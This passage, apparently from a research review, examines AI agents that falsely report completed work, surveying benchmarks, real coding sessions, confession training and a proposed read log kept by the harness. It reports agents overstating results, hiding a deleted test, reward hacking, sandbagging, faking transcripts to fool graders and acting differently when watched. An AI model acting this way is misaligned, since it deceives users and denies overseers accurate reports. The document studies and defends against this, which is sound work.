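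Ma and colleagues define "validation self-awareness" as an agent's disposition to choose a check that fits what it is delivering and to run it without being asked. For a reusable table library, this would mean building it into an application and trying it in a browser as a user would. They report that none of the 18 runs showed this disposition. Agents without the hidden tests wrote unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation. One considered a browser test but decided that "the unit tests cover the logic", and its library failed 33 of the 222 hidden tests.

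Despite its name, validation self-awareness describes what an agent does, not what it knows about itself. An agent that tested only the demo might know this and not care, or might not notice the gap. Ma and colleagues find signs of both. The agents' plans suggest that some deliberately aimed at the tests, while their closing messages suggest that they may not have recognised what was missing.

The study covers one task and two agents, with three runs for each agent under each set of instructions, so it cannot show how common the behaviour is. One set of instructions required agents to pass the tests and cover the rest of the task before finishing, which may have encouraged them to stop at a full score. But the GPT-5.5 agent left library functions dead in two of three runs under the other instructions, which described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

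### Claims of success after a failed task

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares an agent's final claim with the outcome of the whole task. Advani calls it "false success" when an agent claims to have completed a task it failed. The study uses 9,876 public runs of customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or issuing a refund. A program decides whether each run succeeded by comparing the final state of the system with the correct one.

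Agents failed 1,730 of the runs. In 616 of these (35.6%), the closing message claimed a completed action without admitting failure, and in 753 (43.5%) the agent acknowledged that it had not finished. The remaining messages were ambiguous. False successes made up 6.2% of all runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all such claims were false. A user deciding whether to believe "your refund has been processed" needs the 7% figure, because the 35.6% covers only failed runs.

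The share of failures in which the model falsely claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but Advani found that its reasoning tended to consist of arguments that an action should have worked, rather than checks on whether it had.

The share of failures that were false successes also varied by type of task. It was 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Independent checking may discourage false claims, but only the telecom tasks allowed it, and they differ from the others in other ways too.

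False success is broader than overclaiming. If an agent cancels a flight and truthfully reports doing so, but also grants a refund that the airline's rules do not allow, the run counts as a false success because it failed and the closing message claims a completed action. Advani labelled the messages with keyword rules, which cannot reliably separate this case from one in which the agent never cancelled anything. Human labels agreed with the rules in 91.5% of a sample of 200 failed runs, so the rules identify claims of success fairly well.

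Advani also examined AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated personal apps and record "success" or "fail" in a database. In 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%), the agent recorded success. This higher rate is hard to compare with the first because Advani excluded two agent designs that always record success and 3,120 runs that ended without recording anything. The models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are also now old.

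Other models that read the agent's run did not reliably detect false successes. On the customer-service tasks, the best of five judge models scored 0.64 at separating false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished.

### Illusory completion when the evidence is visible

*RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents control robots, suggests that agents often have a way to see the result, so a lack of access may not explain the failures above. It uses the term "illusory completion" for cases where an agent fails a task but claims to have completed it. This happened in 82.1% of failed episodes with Claude Code and 70.9% with Codex.

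Codex succeeded at most tasks, so only 21.8% of its completion claims were false. But in an analysis of 23 tasks, a fresh judge detected 80.9% of Codex's failures from the final images. Codex had made 92.1% of its claims without rechecking. This suggests that the evidence of failure was usually available, but Codex didn't check it.

Feedback about individual actions helped only a little. When the harness reported failed actions, the share of failed episodes that ended with the agent claiming completion fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered that share to 75.0% but did not make the agents succeed more often. A robot can carry out every movement correctly and still leave a cup on the wrong shelf, so a log of successful movements does not show that the task is done.

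Command-line work shows the same pattern. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined all 45 tasks that Kimi K3, running in the openJiuwen harness, failed on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4. The agent ended 35 of these runs with a final report, and in all 35 it stated that it had verified every requirement. In three cases the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something outside its work, such as a fault in its test setup. Compaction occurred in only one of the benchmark's 63 tasks, so lost history does not explain these reports.

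Agents can do much better at avoiding illusory completion. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents write code to control a robot, then state whether they succeeded. GPT-6 Astra in Codex reported the outcome correctly in 68 of 75 attempts, including 54 of its 55 successes, so it must have correctly reported 14 of its 20 failures. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code correctly reported only 12 of its 41 failures. The two agents differ in both model and harness, so the comparison does not show which caused the gap.

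Some models make the opposite mistake and fail to report success after reaching the goal. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which studies agents acting in simulated environments, found that InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported success in 201 of them. Most of its actions after reaching the goal were further movements. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report only 4 of its successes. The study also found models reporting success when they had made no progress, but it leaves open whether they had misjudged the task or were using the report as a default way to end it.

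### What happens in real coding sessions

Benchmarks contain tasks that researchers chose, often because they are difficult. Two studies of real sessions give a better idea of what developers encounter, though neither provides a failure rate for coding agents in general.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. They used a model to extract 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Of these episodes, 22.6% involved inaccurate self-reporting, usually a premature claim that something was finished or working. Because this is a share of complaints, it does not measure how often sessions or reports contain false claims. The method also misses false claims that developers never discovered.

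Inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, but it may not have become more frequent, because total complaints per user message fell. The rise in share was not statistically significant within either command-line or code-editor sessions. Command-line sessions had a higher share of these complaints and became more common in the later data, which may explain part of the rise.

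Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, randomly sampled 500 sessions, whether or not anyone had complained, from SWE-chat, one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used. They selected one work report from each session where available and compared the resulting 435 reports with the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and 100 of those reports contained more than one.

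A claim counted as unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or it went beyond what they established, so the lack of a test was not enough by itself. Yang and colleagues kept reports with unresolved claims in the denominator, so the true share of unfaithful reports in their sample may be higher than 37.2%. But this figure doesn't measure how often a report causes harm, because a miscounted list counts the same as a false claim that a fix is live.

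The sample comes from developers who agreed to log their sessions publicly. It excludes private company code, and abandoned sessions may be missing because they left no committed logs. The researchers say the figure applies to the reports they sampled, not to all the sessions in the collection.

Yang and colleagues separately examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 235 (69.3%), the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Agents misstated whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed, in only 13 claims, and misreported the result of a check in 21. In these cases, agents drew too large a conclusion from work they had done far more often than they invented work.

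| What the agent had | What it reported | What it had not established |
|---|---|---|
| A code checker's summary, filtered to show that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes | "All clean" | That the checker had found no errors; a later check found one |
| A passing start-up test of a plugin with a simulated client | That the plugin should start normally | That it would start in the real program, where it hung |
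| A healthy result from the live service | That the new fix was deployed and healthy | That the result concerned the new version; it came from an older one |

The agent misreported the code checker's result. Its filtered output showed only that the checker had run. The plugin test was too weak, because the simulated client could not reproduce the problem. In the last case, the check may have been good, but the agent attached the result to the wrong version. An agent that remembers only "the check passed" can make any of these mistakes.

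These proportions cover only errors that somebody noticed and an agent admitted, so they may differ from the proportions among all false claims. After a challenge to one of these errors, users sent a median of three more messages before the issue ended, and the agents spent a median of 5.6 minutes responding and running tools. The means were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

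Neither study measures how often agents claim to have read files they never opened, which is the problem Smyth and colleagues studied. A report's coding claims could therefore pass Yang and colleagues' comparison even if the report was based on a misreading of the project.

### When a search agent has enough evidence

Unlike a coding agent, which can often run another test, an agent that answers questions by searching usually has no test to run, so it must judge whether the results it has already found support an answer. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeekBench, a benchmark for examining this judgement.

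SeekBench rates the evidence at each turn of a run on two points. Clarity, C, is 1 if the evidence is unambiguous and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency, Q, is 1 if it contains enough information to answer the question and 0 otherwise. Their sum is the evidence level:

E = C + Q, so E is 0, 1 or 2.

Suppose the question is where a film's director was born. A page that names the director but gives no birthplace is clear but insufficient, so the level is 1. A page that gives the birthplace unambiguously raises the level to 2. Shao and colleagues call this level the "evidence state", but it measures the quality of what the agent found, not whether the agent has seen or checked it.

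Under the researchers' ideal rule, an agent should answer if and only if the evidence level is 2. They call an agent overconfident if it answers without ever reaching that level, and overcautious if it reaches that level but never answers. They tested agents based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Some agents used the model as released, some also had a few worked examples in the prompt, and some had further training through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. In total, they analysed 28,493 runs on seven sets of questions.

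| Agent | Overconfident | Overcautious | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as released | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| With worked examples | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| With reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |

Training nearly halved the rate of overconfident answers, but the calibration error barely moved. The definition of that error helps to explain why. For a single run it is

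CE = Σₖ P(E = k) × |P(answer | E = k) − π(k)|,

where π(k) is 1 when k = 2 and 0 otherwise. Since the ideal rule always gives a definite yes or no, this works out as the share of turns on which the agent made the wrong choice.

If an agent's evidence levels over four turns are 0, 1, 1 and 1 and it answers on the last turn, it answers without enough evidence. That is one wrong choice in four, so its error is 0.25. An agent with levels 0, 1, 2 and 2 that also answers on the last turn has the same error, because it should have answered one turn earlier. The measure counts an unsupported answer and one unnecessary search as equally bad. A user would usually much prefer the extra search, so the separate rates for overconfidence and overcaution are more informative.

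The trained agents were more accurate with good evidence. They were right 31.6% of the time when they answered at level 2, compared with 8.4% without supporting evidence. But even 31.6% is low, given that level 2 evidence is supposed to contain the answer. The small model may have failed to use what it found, or the ratings may have been too generous. GPT-4.1-mini rated the full set of runs, after tests on 190 expert-labelled runs showed substantial but imperfect agreement with people.

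These agents are far weaker than current ones, so the rates are little evidence of how often a modern search agent stops too early, but the comparison between kinds of training is more useful. The trained agents were better at waiting for evidence before they answered, but the search results supported their written reasoning less often than they supported the reasoning of the untrained model given worked examples. Even for that model, the results supported only 27% of reasoning steps on average, and 28% of the steps in which it assessed what it knew or still lacked. Agolli's distinction between using information and being able to assess it applies here too. An agent may learn to stop at a better moment without learning to explain soundly why its evidence is enough.

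## Why reports differ from the record

A transcript can show that an agent's report is false, but not why the agent wrote it. OverclaimBench reaches its verdicts without assuming anything about intent. In their post about the benchmark, *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) raise the separate question of whether models know that their reports mislead. The answer affects which remedy would work, because rewarding honesty won't help a model that cannot work out what it has read, and a better record won't help much if training has favoured reports that hide gaps.

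### Three explanations and their predictions

Suppose again that an agent reports reading legacy.py, a file it never opened. One explanation is that the agent is unable to tell, when it writes the report, that it never received the file's contents, either because compaction has removed the history or because the model is bad at noticing what is absent. Another is that the agent could tell from its context but writes the report out of habit, without looking, since reports on reviews usually describe a complete review. The third is an incentive from training, which gave higher rewards to reports that looked finished, so the model tends to write one even when it has the information that something is missing.

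The explanations differ in how they expect the agent to respond to three changes.

| Change | Inability | Habit | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks neutrally afterwards which files it opened | Still wrong | More accurate, if the question makes the agent look back | Still misleading, if the agent treats its answer as part of the graded work |
| Someone tells it to go through its log first | Still wrong, unless the log restores lost history | Accurate | Slightly better at most, because the agent already had the information |
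| Admitting a gap costs nothing | Still wrong | Little change, because the agent still does not look | Accurate |

These predictions assume that each failure has a single cause, and real failures probably have more than one. Training may also have produced the habit. The incentive explanation does not require a plan to deceive, since reward can make a kind of sentence more likely without the model representing it as a lie.

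### What agents admit when asked

In 2026, researchers gave six models 103 coding tasks with self-contradictory tests, which a model could pass only by reward hacking, meaning getting the score without doing the intended task. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 95 of the tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 83 and GLM 5.1 passed 78, while the other three models passed five or fewer each. After each pass, the researchers asked in the same chat, "Have you reward hacked?" and required a yes or no. Five of the six models admitted it in more than 98% of cases, while Grok 4.20 denied it in three of its five cases.

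The admissions count against the idea that models are generally unable to recover what they have just done. But the researchers questioned only models that had cheated, and the question named the offence, so a model that says yes to any such accusation would get a perfect score. The cheating was also recent and fully visible to the models, whereas an agent reviewing 240 proofs has to keep track of hundreds of tool results. Because the question was neither neutral nor part of the task, the answers cannot show whether the models had earlier failed to look back or had looked back and not reported what they found.

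Yang and colleagues' sample of 339 challenged claims has a similar limitation, because it includes only claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported. A user's objection often includes new evidence, such as an error message, and an agent may also give in simply because someone disagrees. An admission therefore does not prove that the agent could have reported accurately before the challenge.

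Instructions given in advance are better evidence, because they don't tell the agent that it has made a mistake. When Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess and to report anything unusual, far fewer failures went unreported. *Calling the AI bluff* (2026), a small test by the AI services marketplace Earn Honest Dollar, found a larger effect. Sixteen models had to extract details such as a price or an author from web pages that lacked them but contained a decoy, such as an old price. Without further instructions, the models made up the missing detail in 405 of 573 cases (70.7%). When the prompt told them to use "null" for missing values and not to guess, they still made up a detail in 116 of 574 (20.2%). GPT-5.6 Sol went from 30 made-up details in 36 pages to 6.

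The models could evidently tell in many of these cases that the detail was missing, so inability can explain at most the details they still invented after the instruction was added. The test cannot separate habit from incentive, because the instruction both encouraged the models to check the page and made an empty answer acceptable. Each model also did the test only once under each prompt.

Sometimes an agent's reasoning shows that it had the information its report left out. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overselling success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent had to convert a set of tests and deleted one that kept failing. Just before its closing message, it noted in its reasoning that it had removed the test but that most of the core functionality remained intact. It then reported that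 the integration tests had been converted, without mentioning the deletion. The agent may have left it out because training favoured a clean result, or because it was summarising and treated one test as a detail.

Explicit plans to deceive seem to be much rarer than false statements. *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes AI Digest's AI Village, a project in which models work with their own computers. After running 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each, AI Digest had seen many self-serving falsehoods but no case in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then did so. This is some evidence against deliberate lying as the usual cause, although a model may not write down everything that affects its output. It doesn't weaken the incentive explanation, which does not depend on intent.

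### How training can reward a finished look

A simple model shows when a false report pays. Suppose an agent has skipped some files, and a grader gives a reward of V to a report that looks complete. Reading the remaining files would cost the agent k, for instance because longer runs fail more often. If the agent admits the gap, the grader deducts d. If it falsely claims a full review, the grader catches the claim with probability p and deducts L. The options are then worth:

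- finish the review: V − k
- admit the gap: V − d
- claim a full review: V − pL

The false claim is the agent's best option when pL is smaller than both k and d. With k = 3, d = 2 and L = 10, that holds as long as the grader catches fewer than one false claim in five. A grader that sees only the final message will catch very few, so even a small deduction for admitting a gap can make honesty the worse choice.

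Smyth and colleagues discuss two ways training could produce overclaims, and they correspond to different values of k. In specification gaming, the agent satisfies the grader's signal without achieving what the signal stands for. This happens if training includes long or tedious jobs, where k is large and the grader cannot tell a convincing summary from finished work. In goal misgeneralisation, k is small throughout training, so the agent always does the work it reports. An agent that reports completion because it finished then behaves the same way during training as one that reports completion at the end of every job. Their behaviour differs only later, on a job they don't finish.

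Goal misgeneralisation describes how training could produce the habit in the habit explanation. An agent that learned to end every job with a claim of completion would have no reason to check its log first. Specification gaming fits the incentive explanation better. The two problems also need different remedies. A grader that compares reports with transcripts would reduce specification gaming by raising p. But if the training jobs were so easy that the agent never left gaps, it would learn nothing new from this grader about reporting them.

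Indirect evidence suggests that graders favour answers that look finished. Studies cited by Smyth and colleagues found that an assertive tone can make answers seem more factual to human raters, and that training on human feedback can make a model more convincing without making it correspondingly more accurate. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that cheating was concentrated in its hardest agent tasks, as the model above predicts if harder tasks have a larger k. Reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole run, so a high score can reinforce a skipped file or a false sentence along with everything else in the run. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether any of these pressures causes overclaiming. Doing so would require training otherwise identical models with different graders.

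Letting graders see the transcripts can give agents a reason to falsify them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to exploit the scoring of an evaluation. Some of them expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with the transcripts. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. This case was extreme and very different from an ordinary file review, but an agent that falsifies its record to influence a grader can very likely tell what the record should contain.

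Models can also behave differently when told that they are being measured. In November 2026, peralice tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). In other runs, Fable 5.2 described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, which hid what the code did. The model had written the code itself, so the correct numbers were in its context.

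The author calls these results very tentative, and they come from a couple of days' work. The added line changed how often the model cheated, but nobody measured whether it also changed how accurately the model described its work. Still, if a sentence about measurement can change an agent's behaviour this much, its answer to a question that sounds like part of a test may not show how it reports without that cue.

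### What retraining after o3 changed

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. To fix this, OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it could not complete impossible tasks, and GPT-5 then gave far fewer confident answers about missing images and broken tools. This is the result we would expect if training incentives caused the false claims.

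The three GPT-5.6 models came out after this retraining, and they did worse on OverclaimBench than the other models. They left files unopened in 219 runs and misled the user in 205 of them (93.6%), explicitly claiming a complete review in 106 and not mentioning the gap in 99. They admitted the gap in the remaining 14. The nine models from other developers misled the user in 417 of 555 incomplete runs (75.1%).

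These figures are consistent with the incentive explanation, because the two kinds of task offer different choices. When a task is impossible, the agent can only admit this or pretend to have finished, and after retraining of this kind, admission scores higher. An agent reviewing 240 proofs could read them all, so a grader might reasonably give a low score to a report admitting that it had skipped half. The deduction d could therefore stay high for such jobs even if retraining removed it for impossible ones. A model trained this way might learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it skipped work it could have done.

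The comparison has other possible explanations. OpenAI may have changed its training between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6, and only the GPT models ran in Codex. Whatever the cause, the retraining did not produce a general tendency to report gaps. Smyth and colleagues doubt that any narrow correction would, because they think models are under pressure to make their work look finished throughout post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. They cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that learned to exploit their graders and then misbehaved more widely. Standard safety training removed the misbehaviour in chat-like tests but not in agentic ones.

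### Rewarding confessions separately

If d were zero, so that the main report carried no penalty for admitting to skipped files, an agent could skip most of them, say so and still collect the full reward. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way round this that OpenAI has been testing. After the model has given its answer, it writes a second text, the confession, which a separate judge rewards only for honesty. Admitting to cheating in the confession does not reduce the reward the model earned for its answer.

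The confession judge can make mistakes too, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be the easiest way to satisfy it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so faking earns more reward on average. In its confession, the model might also fool the judge half the time by denying that it cheated. But it could instead point to the line of code that does the cheating, which the judge can easily verify. Honesty earns more reward as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time.

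One test of this used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, and it learned to put a number such as "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting these failures in the answers. Over the same period, the accuracy of the model's confessions rose to nearly 100%, even though the same judge scored them.

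In one published example, a letter from a chef, the model noted in its reasoning that its word counts "may not be exact" but still labelled the sentences with the required numbers. In its confession, it said that it had not met the requirement and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words. So the model could recognise the failure, and did report it when it had a separate place to do so.

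However, the confession format not only removes the penalty for admissions but also makes the model list everything a good answer should have done and check its answer against each item. If the habit explanation is right, the checking alone should lead to an improvement. A fair comparison would need a model that goes through the same list while the judge still scores its admissions as part of the task.

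Barak and colleagues tested a model from a later, somewhat improved training run on several kinds of bad behaviour that differed from its training tasks. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to name the behaviour and state that it had failed an objective because of it. Before training, it was more often unsure whether it had misbehaved. When it had not misbehaved, training changed its confessions only slightly, so it had not simply learned to confess to everything.

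Results seemed to get worse on one test, which concerned sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model had a reason to underperform because it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted to giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say why. An agent could similarly admit that it had left files unopened but give a misleading reason.

Models also failed to confess more often when they had misunderstood the task than when they had intentionally broken its rules. Confession training cannot reveal a mistake that the model doesn't recognise. An agent that misread a specification and wrote a test to match its misreading could honestly report that it had tested everything. Such failures come more from inability than from incentives, and rewarding honesty more strongly would not remove them.

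No one has tried confession training on overclaims about files, though they look well suited to it because a judge with the transcript could easily check which files the agent had opened. But a confession does not correct the report itself, so a user who reads only the report would be no better off. In the model of rewards above, the false claim still earns V − pL, and the agent then earns a further reward for admitting it.

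Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, used supervised examples instead of a reward. They trained models to make factual mistakes some of the time and then admit them when asked, aiming to get the models to disclose hidden objectives as well. The training creates the errors that the model learns to admit. A model that already answers honestly about everything in its training set would learn little from more examples of honest answers. For the same reason, training an agent to describe its coverage accurately probably requires runs in which it has skipped something.

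A confession can also be wrong when it contradicts the report. Agolli extends the example of 1,000 challenged conclusions by giving the agent's self-assessment a clue of its own. The self-assessment is right about 920 of them, but it rejects 101 conclusions that the agent keeps, and 57 of those are sound. Suppose a sound conclusion earns one point, an unsound one loses one, and each check deducts 0.2. Reporting all 101 unchecked earns 13 points, and withdrawing them earns none. Checking each one and reporting only the sound ones earns 36.8. On these made-up numbers, it is best to treat a disagreement between a report and a confession as a reason to check, and for a file review the transcript makes that check easy.

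### What models can tell about their own states

If models had no access to their own internal states, inability would more plausibly explain at least some false reports. Models can produce convincing descriptions of themselves from their training data alone, so Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided asking them to describe themselves. The study instead followed the logic of animal experiments, in which the animals have to act on what they know.

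In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a difficult question or hand it to a teammate, after seeing how often the teammate was right on earlier questions. The goal is to maximise the team's correct answers, so the model should hand over the questions it would probably get wrong. Ackerman compared these choices with the model's results on the same questions in an earlier test, after adjusting for visible signs of difficulty such as subject and question length. The strongest relationship across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

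Whether a model answers a question correctly is a rough measure of its confidence. For models whose answer probabilities were available, Ackerman could instead measure how evenly the probability was spread over the options. With this measure, the correlation with delegation rose to nearly 0.5 for the best model. Models therefore seem to use some internal sign of uncertainty, but only weakly.

Part of the weakness may come from how training shaped the models' behaviour. Some models rarely let their teammate answer, even when the teammate had been right every time. OpenAI's models showed a significant bias towards answering themselves in all but one comparison, and the bias was strongest in GPT-5. A model with this bias would do badly at the game even if it knew which questions it would get wrong. Context matters too, since models changed their answers on nearly 30% of the questions they chose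 to answer, although nothing in the game gave them a reason to.

The Second Chance Game asks whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test, but not the answer it gave. It learns that its answer was wrong and has to choose a different one, which it can do reliably only if it can work out what it said before. Because models sometimes change their answers anyway, Ackerman ran a control in which the prompt stated that the earlier answer had been lost. If g is the share of answers that change in the game and b the share that change in the control, the score is

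(g − b) / (1 − b).

For example, if b = 0.3 and g = 0.44, the score would be 0.2. Recent models had modest success. Some appeared to use other strategies, but none of the alternatives Ackerman tested could explain the GPT models' results.

An agent that has lost its history to compaction is in a similar position. It might predict, perhaps correctly, that it would have opened the settings file first, but this is a guess about its tendencies and cannot replace a record of what it did.

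*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) argues that models can pass some introspection tests without monitoring themselves. It re-examines two kinds of experiment. In the first, models learn to predict labels that researchers have derived from the models' internal states. A simple classifier given only the input did as well as the models, and when the researchers reassigned the labels so that the meaning of the text no longer helped, the models fell close to chance. The second is Lindsey's test of whether models notice concepts planted in their internal states. Three open-weight models could not reliably tell such an intervention from an odd change to the prompt, so they may have been detecting that something was unusual, whether in the prompt or in their internal states.

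Their criterion for a test of introspection is that the input t alone reveals little about the label y that the model has to report, while the internal states h(t) that t produces reveal a lot about it. Their study did not include Ackerman's games, and he controlled for several visible signs of difficulty. A similar objection could still apply if the models used features of the questions that he did not measure.

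An agent's report on its reading does not have to meet this criterion. If the context contains the whole run, the agent needs only to read its own history, as it would read another agent's. Weak introspection is therefore little evidence for the inability explanation in short runs. It matters more for questions that the transcript cannot answer, such as whether a claim in the report came from a file or from the model's training.

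Research on internal states also suggests that models can carry information they do not report. In the older comparison that Agolli cites, a classifier detected a model's errors better than the model's own verdict did (0.85 against 0.74). The probabilities the model gave to its answer could match much of such classifiers' performance on new sets of questions. Singh and colleagues discuss a newer experiment by Macar and colleagues on Gemma 3 27B, in which adding one learned pattern to the model's internal states improved its reports of planted concepts by about 75% while leaving the underlying computation largely intact. The model's threshold for reporting, which is set partly by training after the initial stage, seems to have limited its reports. Neither experiment tested reports about files.

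### Matching explanations to failures

Inability cannot be the main reason agents in OverclaimBench falsely claimed to have reviewed everything. It is hard to notice three unread files out of a hundred, but an agent that has opened one proof out of 240 can know it hasn't read them all without checking which ones it missed. If this difficulty caused most overclaims, agents should make fewer of them when they have skipped almost everything, but they made about as many. Claude Opus 5's detailed admissions also show that at least one model can give an accurate account after a long review.

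The available evidence does not separate the two remaining explanations, habit and incentive, because both predict that agents will claim completion regardless of how much they have read. Differences between developers suggest that training affects the form of the report. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or falsely claimed a complete review, while Grok-4.6 usually did neither, though the two models ran in different harnesses, which may also explain the difference. Even if training is responsible, it could have worked through incentive, by rewarding a certain kind of report, or through habit, by establishing a stock way of ending one.

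The strongest evidence for the incentive explanation comes from the o3 case, where the developer blamed its own graders, and from cases where the model's reasoning mentions a problem that its report conceals. Simple instructions affect whether models invent web-page details or leave tool failures unreported, but either explanation could account for this. A strict answer format is a separate cause, because it can leave the model no room to admit a problem.

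Inability is the better explanation when the agent no longer has the information. After a summary has changed "listed B" to "reviewed B", or a subagent has returned only its findings, the main agent cannot tell what happened without going back to the original log or files. It could still say that it does not know, so a confident claim probably requires both inability and one of the other explanations. When Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 chose to use subagents, 24 of 43 incomplete reviews (56%) explicitly claimed full coverage, compared with 63 of 85 (74%) without subagents. The agents may have been more careful about work they had not seen, but they also chose when to delegate, so the difference may come from the kinds of jobs they delegated.

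An agent may also be unable to report accurately because its test was weak. If it misreads a requirement, it misjudges what a passing test establishes. It has the whole specification in its context, but rereading its log will only turn up the same passing test. Prompting it to look back, or letting it confess without penalty, would not correct this mistake.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

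*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares what a model says under pressure with what it says in response to neutral questions about its beliefs. For agents, both can also be compared with the transcript, which shows what the model should believe about its own reading.

Researchers could take review jobs like those in OverclaimBench and save each run just before the agent writes its report, keeping only runs whose full history is still in the context. They would continue each saved run many times under different conditions. In every condition, the agent would receive a list of 40 filenames, 20 it had opened and 20 it had not, and state whether it had received the contents of each. Separate copies of the run would write the ordinary report, so the questions could not influence it.

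The score would be the share of opened files that the agent says it opened, minus the share of unopened files that it says it opened. An agent that says it opened every file gets 1 − 1 = 0, and one that says it opened none gets 0 − 0 = 0. An agent that says it opened 19 of 20 opened files and 15 of 20 unopened ones gets 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.2. This avoids the main weakness of asking only agents that have cheated, because an agent that confesses to everything scores 0.

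Two changes to the test, applied separately, together and not at all, would give four conditions. The first change requires the agent to start by copying out every tool call that returned a file's contents. The second adds a statement to the prompt that gaps will not count against the agent and that a second agent will read whatever remains. If the score rises only when the agent copies out its log, habit is the better explanation. If the score rises when there is no penalty for admitting gaps, even without the instruction to copy out the log, incentive is the better explanation. A score near zero in all four conditions would point to inability. The researchers could then repeat the test after compaction, with and without the original log, to measure how much of the problem comes from lost history.

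A further condition would put a correct list of opened and unopened files into the context just before the agent writes its ordinary report, so that it would not have to reconstruct what it had opened and would have little to look up. If the agent still claimed a full review, incentive would be the most likely reason, though it could also have written its usual closing lines without consulting the list.

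The agent may not believe a promise that it will not be penalised for an admission, and the Fable 5.2 results suggest that some models react strongly to statements about what a test measures. To depend less on what the agent believes, researchers could train a classifier to predict from the model's internal states, as the agent begins its report, whether it has received a given file. If the classifier succeeds while the report is wrong, the information was present in those states. If it succeeds only after the agent has copied out its log, the agent had probably not worked out the answer until then. Following the argument of Singh and colleagues, the classifier would have to beat one given only the filename, since some files are more likely to be read than others.

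The more expensive addition is to train two copies of the same model on the same long jobs. The grader would read only the final report for one copy, but would also check the transcript for the other. Both copies would start with the same abilities and have the same opportunities to skip files. If only the copy whose transcript was checked learned to admit its gaps, that would be direct evidence that the reward causes overclaiming.

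## Keeping the record outside the model

The harness runs every tool call, so it can record what reached the model without asking the model. This record survives compaction because the harness stores it outside the context. A program can also find unread files almost instantly by comparing the record with a list of files, whereas a model has to search its whole context for something that isn't there.

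### A minimal log

The log relies on fingerprints, short codes that a program computes from a file's contents. If even one character of the file changes, the fingerprint almost certainly changes too. The harness then follows five steps:

1. List the files that the task covers.
2. When a tool returns text from a file, record the path, the line range and the file's fingerprint.
3. When the agent runs a check, record the command, the result and the fingerprints of the files it tested.
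4. Before the report goes out, recompute the fingerprints and mark an entry out of date if its file has changed.
5. Make the agent cite a log entry for each claim, and flag any claim whose entry is missing, incomplete or out of date.

In the folder of five files, the user wants to know whether every file sets the timeout to 30 seconds. With made-up line counts and fingerprints, the log would look like this when the agent writes its report:

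| Entry | Event | Lines | Fingerprint then | Fingerprint now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Read server.py | 1–310 of 310 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| R2 | Read client.py | 1–120 of 120 | a94b | a94b |
| R3 | Read settings.yaml | 1–40 of 40 | 03df | 91aa |
| C1 | Timeout test on server.py passed | – | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| R4 | Read worker.py | 1–400 of 900 | e5b2 | e5b2 |

The agent's draft states that each file sets the timeout to 30 seconds. The claims about server.py and client.py pass. The harness flags settings.yaml because its fingerprint has changed, worker.py because R4 stops at line 400, and legacy.py because the agent has no entry to cite. The harness can then return the draft to the agent, which can either read what is missing or state the gaps in the draft.

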